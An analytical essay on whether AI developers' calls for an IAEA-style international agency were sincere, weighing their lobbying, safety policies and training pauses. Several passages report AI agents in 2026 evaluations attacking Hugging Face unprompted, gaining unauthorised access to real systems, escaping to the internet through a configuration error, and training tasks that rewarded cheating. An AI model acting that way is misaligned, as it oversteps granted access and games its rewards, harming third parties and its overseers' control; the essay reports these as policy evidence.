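# AI Developers' Calls for International Oversight and Their Opposition to Binding Rules

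## What AI company leaders proposed in 2023 and what a nuclear-style agency does

In 2023 the heads of several companies building the most capable AI systems asked governments to regulate their industry, and some wanted part of that regulation to be international. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went furthest. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), its chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority for the most powerful AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activity under agreements with states. On 20 June, Time magazine published European Commission documents about OpenAI's dealings with EU officials. According to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), the documents showed that the company had pressed for a weaker AI Act, the EU's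 general law on artificial intelligence.

The contradiction is a little less sharp than the two dates suggest. OpenAI sent officials the main document, a white paper, in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and could have changed its mind over the next eight months. But Altman was still criticising the Act in May 2023, and other companies had similar records. This raises the question of whether company leaders who supported international governance wanted rules that would forbid them something or arrangements that would leave the decisions with them.

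There are three main explanations for the companies' support for international oversight. It may have been sincere but meant for systems far more powerful than any on the market. It may have served to steer governments towards distant or voluntary arrangements and away from imminent laws. Or the companies may have wanted binding rules that would burden their rivals more than themselves. The explanation may differ among OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, whose leaders asked for different things even in 2023.

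### Four things that "regulation" can mean

Much of the argument depends on which kind of rule a speaker had in mind.

- A binding rule is an obligation in law or treaty whose breach has legal consequences. The AI Act's duties for "high risk" systems are an example. Perrigo lists transparency, traceability and human oversight among them.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce. In Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint of 25 May 2023, the company promised the White House that it would implement the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines from the US standards institute NIST.
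- Licensing means that an activity may not begin until an authority has approved it. Microsoft proposed this in the same blueprint, for the training and deployment of powerful models.
- A prohibition, or red line, forbids a use, a behaviour or a development step outright, whatever safeguards or disclosures accompany it. The AI Act's ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct or traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, is one.

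Licensing, like prohibition, is binding and can stop a company from doing something, but a company that meets a licence's conditions may go ahead. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a strict licensing regime without asking for anything to be prohibited.

### OpenAI's proposal, clause by clause

OpenAI's proposal concerned superintelligence, which its leaders defined as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

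The blog post's central sentence proposes that any development effort above a certain threshold, set by capability or by resources such as computing power, fall under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on how widely developers deploy a system and how securely they keep it. The first three powers let the authority learn what a developer has built, while the last changes what the developer may do. Restrictions on deployment take effect once the model exists. The list does not include stopping a training run, but it ends in "etc." and the post is short, so the omission may not mean much.

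A separate passage comes closer to limiting development itself. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the leading efforts need some coordination, and they offered two ways of getting it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many current efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree", with the new organisation's backing, to hold the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". A real limit of this kind would tightly constrain developers, but OpenAI gave no figure for the rate and no unit for measuring capability. The "we" who would make the agreement are the developers, with the organisation in a supporting role.

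OpenAI suggested that, as a first step, companies "could voluntarily agree" to start on elements of what the agency "might one day require", and that individual countries could then implement the requirements. The international authority would come last, and OpenAI attached no date or trigger to any stage. This order is defensible, since voluntary practice often shows regulators what is workable, but it meant that the only step anyone could take immediately had no legal force.

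OpenAI's leaders proposed a deliberately narrow scope for the agency. It should concentrate on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave issues such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They placed the systems of the day below that threshold, so the agency would have had no system to inspect when the proposal was published, not even GPT-4. In their view, the risks of those systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and applying similar standards to them would weaken the focus on the dangerous ones.

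The three authors did not propose a halt to development. They argued that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits and that preventing it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders grows, and a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. But falling costs and new entrants would also make a yearly limit on growth harder to enforce, and the authors thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making their agency workable. If such tracking can enforce slow growth, it is not obvious why it could not enforce a halt. Developers may have more reason to comply with a limit that still lets them advance, but the authors did not argue this.

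### Altman before the Senate

Altman had testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, six days before the blog post, alongside IBM's Christina Montgomery and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing contains a more concrete and more domestic plan than the blog post. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that would license every development effort beyond a set level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Second, he proposed safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he proposed independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

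Altman proposed full licensing. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that losing a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. He did not propose starting with voluntary steps, and he wanted the United States to act first.

Altman did not settle on a threshold for licensing. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw its line, Altman said that an amount of computing power would be easiest to use, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities. Pressed for examples, he offered a model that can persuade or manipulate people and influence what they believe, or one that could help to create novel biological agents. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the capacity of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, so a threshold set at persuasion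 might have covered products already on sale or close to it. However, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. The two answers would lead to very different laws, though Altman told Ossoff he was speaking off the cuff and may just have been imprecise.

Senator Dick Durbin doubted that a US agency could do anything about AI from abroad. Altman replied that effective rules needed something global and that there was precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA." He argued that few companies make the chips that large models need and that the United States has power over those companies, so it could set standards that other countries would have to join. When Graham raised China, Altman added that the result "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set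 of controls had global effect.

Altman also endorsed one outright prohibition, almost in passing. Graham asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target, and Altman answered, "I think we shouldn't allow that." The ban concerned a military use, not anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

Montgomery, by contrast, said IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency. She cited with approval the EU's Act, which would outlaw certain uses as too dangerous. Support for prohibitions therefore does not always come with support for strong oversight, such as a licensing agency. Altman's position later changed. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

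### What other leaders asked for

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, gave the most detailed account of licensing. In its blueprint, it endorsed Altman's call and wrote that such issues should not rest on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone". A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a highly capable model. The conditions might include advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by outside experts before release, and checkpoints along the way. Data centres would also need licences and would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements. Their operators might also have to know their customers, as banks must, and report very large uses of computing power to a regulator.

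Like OpenAI, Microsoft wanted to exempt most existing models and cover only the small number at the frontier. It suggested starting with a threshold based on computing power, which it called imperfect, and later moving to one based on capability. The licensing would be national, but one of its purposes was international cooperation, because a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cross borders so easily. In September, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put forward a legislative framework, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) again supported licensing, backing the senators' proposed regime under an independent oversight body. These were requests for binding rules that Congress could have written that year.

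Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was vaguer. *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023) quotes his Financial Times article of 22 May, in which he called AI "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well" and wrote that international cooperation would be "key", particularly between the United States and Europe. In the passages Prakash quotes, he does not propose an agency or say what powers one should have. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, openly preferred a voluntary commitment. He said that month that government rules written too early tend to be restrictive, and that he would "much rather" see the key players agree among themselves not to race to the bottom.

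In October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, outlined a sequence of three institutions to the Guardian (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). The first would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments and has no authority over anyone's emissions. The second would be an AI safety counterpart of CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together. The third, which might follow, would be a counterpart of the IAEA that "actually audits these things", as quoted by OODA Loop. Only the third could oblige a company to do anything, and Hassabis qualified it with "maybe" and "one day". His position later hardened, and in July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced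 models (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

That October, others proposed only the equivalent of the climate panel. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, argued for one with Schmidt in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, a larger group that included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put forward design principles for such a body. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a panel that would assess and validate scientific evidence to inform policymakers and the public. Good evidence may well have to come before good rules, but a panel of this kind has no inspectors and makes no rules, so we can infer little from its sponsors' support about whether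 they would have accepted either.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also said on 12 June that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to MalaysiaNow (2023). He cautioned that only member states, not the UN's own staff, could create such an agency, the Ukrainian outlet Babel reported. Most of the company proposals did not include this caution.

### How the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty divide the work

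The IAEA dates from 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. Article II directs the agency to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its own assistance does not serve a military purpose. Article III lets it apply safeguards, which are checks on nuclear material and facilities, where states ask for them or have agreed to them. The Statute does not forbid members to build nuclear weapons. France was a member when it tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the test broke no agency rule.

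The prohibition is in a different treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under Article II, every party that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises not to make or acquire one. Article III requires those parties to accept IAEA safeguards so that the agency can verify that they keep the promise.

IAEA checks generally begin when a state makes a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit, measure the material and compare it with the state's accounts, and they rely on seals and cameras between visits. They look for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including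 to undeclared sites, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a state's breach of its agreement to the Director General, who passes their findings to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach, and it reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are modest. It can cut off assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

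The division of labour is clearest in states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have not joined the treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects only the sites that those two governments have agreed to open. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Quartz, in an article on OpenAI's proposal, cited North Korea's expulsion of inspectors as a reason to doubt that an AI agency on this model would do better, along with budget cuts that had left the IAEA struggling to keep up with inspections.

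An "IAEA for AI", taken literally, is therefore only half of an arrangement, because the agency would need a rule to check against, and states would have to agree on that rule first. It would also need something to count. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because large training runs need many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI's leaders described the agency fairly clearly, but nobody had yet written the "safety standards" they proposed, and their yearly limit on growth had no number. Hassabis's auditing body would also need a standard to audit against.

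The agency can be useful before the prohibition exists. The IAEA opened thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so when governments agreed on the ban, they already had an inspectorate to verify compliance.

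## The view that the support was real but meant for more powerful systems

The simplest defence of the companies is that their positions never conflicted. Their leaders wanted strict rules for systems far more powerful than any on the market, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted weaker ones. But the draft AI Act would have applied to existing products, so the companies could object to particular rules in it without contradicting what their leaders had called for.

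This defence makes a claim about timing and a claim about drafting. Anthropic's chief executive set out the timing claim fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, Amodei (2026) wrote, because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own, and they could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree. Developers would therefore have learned little from them about alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its makers intend.

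Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because developers were using it to build its successors. And in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He now wanted "pacing", meaning slowing gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

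Altman moved in the same direction. In 2025 he had wanted regulation that would not slow the industry down. After the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a 30 November post, which NDTV Profit (2026) printed in full, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people and admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

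The requests became stronger as the systems did, as the timing claim predicts. But without a fixed threshold, a company can always say that dangerous systems are slightly more powerful than its current ones. OpenAI has at least given outsiders something to check. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. With suitable tools and little human direction, Astra can find unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems. OpenAI can hardly oppose a binding rule on models like Astra by arguing that such models don't exist yet.

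The claim about drafting is harder to test, because nearly every bill has real faults, and a company that wants no law will point to the same faults as a company that wants a better one. One useful sign is whether the objector describes a rule that would still bind it. Anthropic has done so in general terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. It also favours harmonising rules across countries. For the shorter run, however, it suggests independent review through voluntary mechanisms.

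### Why a company may want a rule that it will not follow alone

Anthropic's policy also contains the main argument in the companies' defence. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective-action problem, because everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by carrying on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

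In this invented example, two companies can each hold back or race. The numbers are illustrative payoffs, where higher is better and company A's comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios also compared the AI companies' situation to one.

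Suppose a regulator fines any company that races. A fine of 1.5 cuts the payoff from racing against a cautious rival from 4 to 2.5. That is less than the 3 each company gets when both hold back, so neither has a reason to start racing. Any fine above 1 has this effect. But a fine of 1.5 may not end a race already under way. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so A keeps racing. Joint restraint and a joint race are then both stable, and each company will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A fine above 2 removes the need for that confidence, because racing against a racing rival then yields less than the 0 from holding back. Holding back is then best whatever the rival does, so both companies get 3 and neither pays the fine.

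Suppose instead that the rule covers only A. B's payoffs have not changed, so B still races. With a fine of 1.5, A also races, pays the fine and gets 0.5 instead of the 2 it would get without the rule. With a fine above 2, A holds back and gets 0 while B gets 4. Each company therefore prefers an effective rule on both (3) to no rule (2), and no rule to a rule on itself alone (0 or little more). A company with these payoffs could sincerely lobby for a global rule and against a national one. It would do best under a strict rule that covered only its rival, which would give it 4.

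The game shows that the companies' position is coherent, but it cannot show that they hold it sincerely, because it assumes that both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If we swap those two payoffs, so that each company gets 3 from a joint race and 2 from joint restraint, the companies race because they prefer that outcome, and a fine takes away something they want. They might still make the same speeches about coordination.

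Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes it risky for the companies to agree among themselves to hold back. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that uncertainty about antitrust discourages the leading developers from cooperating even on safety. Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging and would need government support. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. This was a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

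Anthropic has gone further with a conditional promise. In a passage that the Lawfare contributor quotes, it wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that expects its rivals to keep racing can make this promise without expecting to slow down. A sceptical software developer dismissed Anthropic's promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept" in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

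I would put more weight on steps that let others check compliance, because a company that planned to cheat would have reason to avoid them. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed this but thought neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

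### Why competition does not explain opposition to the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell there, so in the game's terms the Act binds both players rather than one company and not its rivals. Companies that wanted joint restraint should have preferred a strict version of the Act to none, but OpenAI had pressed for a weaker one.

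The companies can reasonably reply that the Act does not bind development elsewhere. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A developer can train a powerful model in the United States or China, use it internally, sell it in other regions and launch in Europe late or never. Anthropic describes a race to build the next model, and a rule about sales in one region cannot stop that race. A company that complies in Europe may also bear costs that a rival with no European business avoids.

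The competition argument works best as a defense of opposing rules that would slow training. It does little to justify OpenAI's lobbying in 2022, which concerned the Act's duties on "high risk" systems. Those duties apply to everyone who sells such a system in Europe, and they have little effect on how fast anyone trains the next one. Rivals from outside Europe must also meet them or give up a large market. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the claims about timing and drafting to defend its objections to the Act.

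### Changes to the companies' own safety policies

A company's own policies can also show its attitude to restraint. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and set safeguards for each. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

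Anthropic's stated reason was the collective-action problem. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, while security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model is only a recommendation.

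Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

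An appendix to the new policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. It does not promise to delay if competitors move ahead quickly with weak safeguards. This is roughly how a company in the game would behave if it wanted joint restraint but feared holding back alone. Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

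Two things in this episode count against Anthropic. First, it gave up the pledge before it had to. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Second, Williams and Freund argue that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should press hard for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of this, though they acknowledge that the political climate was difficult. Amodei's November essay, which sets out principles for a federal law, partly answers their criticism.

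Williams and Freund, however, came to think that openly dropping a pledge was better than keeping one the company would not honour. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, and Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. Still, the policy remains easy to change, and Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May 2026.

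According to press coverage of the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If that is right, neither company's policy is an unconditional promise of restraint, and Anthropic's February change brought it closer to the position OpenAI already held.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

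Both companies nevertheless held back some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI needed the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

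During the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI had begun a separate slowdown of Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so it slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

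In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a newer model after internal safety tests.

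Anthropic's summer pause had a similar cause. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Anthropic said it aimed to add several layers of protection where it had largely relied on one.

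Some of Anthropic's restraint came earlier. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in April it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, and some environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

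In the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Amodei's main reasons were to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

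### Whether a pause after an incident is evidence of sincerity

A pause that follows an incident is weak evidence that a company supports collective restraint. When a company's agents have broken into other firms' systems, it has selfish reasons to stop and make repairs, because it may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and agents that can escape a test environment may also threaten its own network. Failure to pause would have been damning, but almost any well-run firm would have paused, probably including one with no interest in collective restraint.

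Most of OpenAI's restraint in 2026 fits this description. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said it had made the September pause "at a real competitive cost" and used it to argue for shared standards, so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. It did not mention the incident that had led to the pause. The slowdown of Astra is better evidence, because the model had harmed nobody and OpenAI was applying a rule it had written in advance. But the slowdown came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under unusual scrutiny. The shelved release could also be better evidence than the pauses, if safety tests were the only reason for it.

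By the same test, Anthropic's summer pause is weak evidence. Its April freeze is somewhat stronger because it came before the July incidents, though a company also has commercial reasons to fix faulty training tasks. In an older example that involved no incident either, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company had held back its first model for roughly six months because of doubts about safety.

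The six-week delay is Anthropic's best evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to proceed. Amodei publicised the delay 11 days after the company's stock-market debut, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. But Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and had listed slower progress than competitors among the risks. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

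If the delay was real and costly, it also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February. The company held back without a matching promise from its rivals, and evidently judged that it could bear the loss. Unlike the two companies in the game, real companies can hold back by degrees, so the collective-action argument explains why a developer will not stop for a year on its own, but not why it cannot commit in advance to shorter delays. Williams and Freund had suggested that Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments when it rewrote its policy, and its later conduct supports their view.

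None of these pauses is direct evidence of whether a company wants binding rules, since a cautious company may still prefer to decide for itself when to stop. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His own company's delay is self-regulation, because Anthropic chose when to begin it and will choose when to end it.

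## The view that the support steered governments towards distant or voluntary rules

Some critics think the companies wanted to keep decisions of this kind in their own hands, and that supporting international oversight helped them do so. On this view, endorsing a remote international body commits a company to little, because the body may never exist. The endorsement earns trust, which gets the company's lobbyists a friendlier hearing. It also weakens the case for laws that would bind companies now, because legislators can tell themselves that the real solution lies elsewhere. The argument does not require anyone to have lied, since a chief executive can sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer responses that leave the company free.

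### How the steering would work

If company leaders talk mostly about future catastrophe, legislators may spend less time on the products already on sale. OpenAI's 2023 proposal openly separated the two, comparing the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, noted that governments and corporations dominated the talk of AI safety, and feared that it would give harmful AI a "veneer of safety". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the companies were again talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Her comments appeared in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

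Fear of catastrophe can also lead to strict laws, and some of the companies' harshest critics share that fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, worries about AI-assisted bioweapons and nuclear war. He objects to how the companies use the alarm they raise, arguing that their talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will" when the public has finally begun to demand action.

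Calls for an international agency also move the question of regulation to a slower forum. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect more than sixteen years later. In May 2023, the EU's AI Act was about a year from adoption, while the agency OpenAI proposed had no draft treaty. An international body also needs the consent of states that distrust one another. A company that expects those states to fail to agree can support the body without ever having to oppose it.

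OpenAI's own statements do not fit this step well, because Altman asked senators for a domestic licensing agency and did not ask them to wait for a treaty. A legislator might still have concluded from the references to the IAEA that national law could wait, but that would have been a side effect of his testimony.

The companies then offer voluntary commitments, which often describe what the companies already do. Politicians can announce these within weeks, and anyone who later drafts a law may start from them.

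Finally, the companies object to each concrete proposal. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how the US government accepted that industry expertise should lead, and how much of the tech industry then fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act fits this pattern.

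*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares the industry's resistance to regulation with a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from earlier fights over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies cast doubt on the risks and called for more evidence before anyone acted. The comparison only partly fits the leaders who called for international oversight, because they may have sought delay but did not deny the risks. Altman and Amodei have told governments that their product might be dangerous, whereas tobacco companies denied that theirs was.

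### A worked example

Suppose a company faces a 50% chance of a domestic rule that would cost it 100. If endorsing an international agency lowers that chance to 40%, the rule's expected cost falls from 50 to 40, so the endorsement saves the company an expected 10.

The endorsement also makes the agency one percentage point more likely. The agency would cost the company 1,000, but not for years. If the delay is ten years, a discount rate of 7% roughly halves that cost to 500 in today's terms, so the extra percentage point costs the company 5. The company therefore gains 5 overall, even though the regulator it supports would cost it ten times as much as the rule it hopes to avoid.

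In general, a developer gains from the endorsement if *a* × *C* is greater than *b* × *d* × *A*, where *a* is the fall in the chance of the domestic rule, *C* is that rule's cost, *b* is the rise in the chance of the agency, *A* is the agency's cost, and *d* is the share of the agency's cost left after the delay. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

| Assumption | Saved on the domestic rule | Added cost of the agency | Net gain |
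|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The agency arrives without delay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The agency's chance rises by 3 points | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| The domestic rule's chance falls by only 2 points | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| The domestic rule's chance rises by 5 points | −5 | 5 | −10 |

The last row may be the most realistic challenge to the steering view. A chief executive who tells senators that AI could do enormous harm may make them more willing to legislate. Altman testified in May 2023 before a subcommittee whose senior Democrat and Republican were Blumenthal and Hawley, and the two senators proposed their licensing regime that September. The hearing does not seem to have reduced their concern, though Congress did not pass their plan.

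The example also assumes that the agency would hurt the company. A company that wanted joint restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, might instead value an effective agency at 1,000. The extra percentage point would then be worth 5 to it, and it would gain 15 in total from endorsing the agency. Both kinds of company would endorse the agency, so we cannot tell from an endorsement alone which kind of company made it.

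Once governments begin serious negotiations over an international agency, a company that supported it only to steer them towards distant or voluntary rules should lose its enthusiasm, while a company that wanted the agency should become more specific about it. At that stage, supporting the agency brings less delay, and a leading company's support probably matters more to the outcome.

### What research on lobbying has found

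*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of these tactics. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

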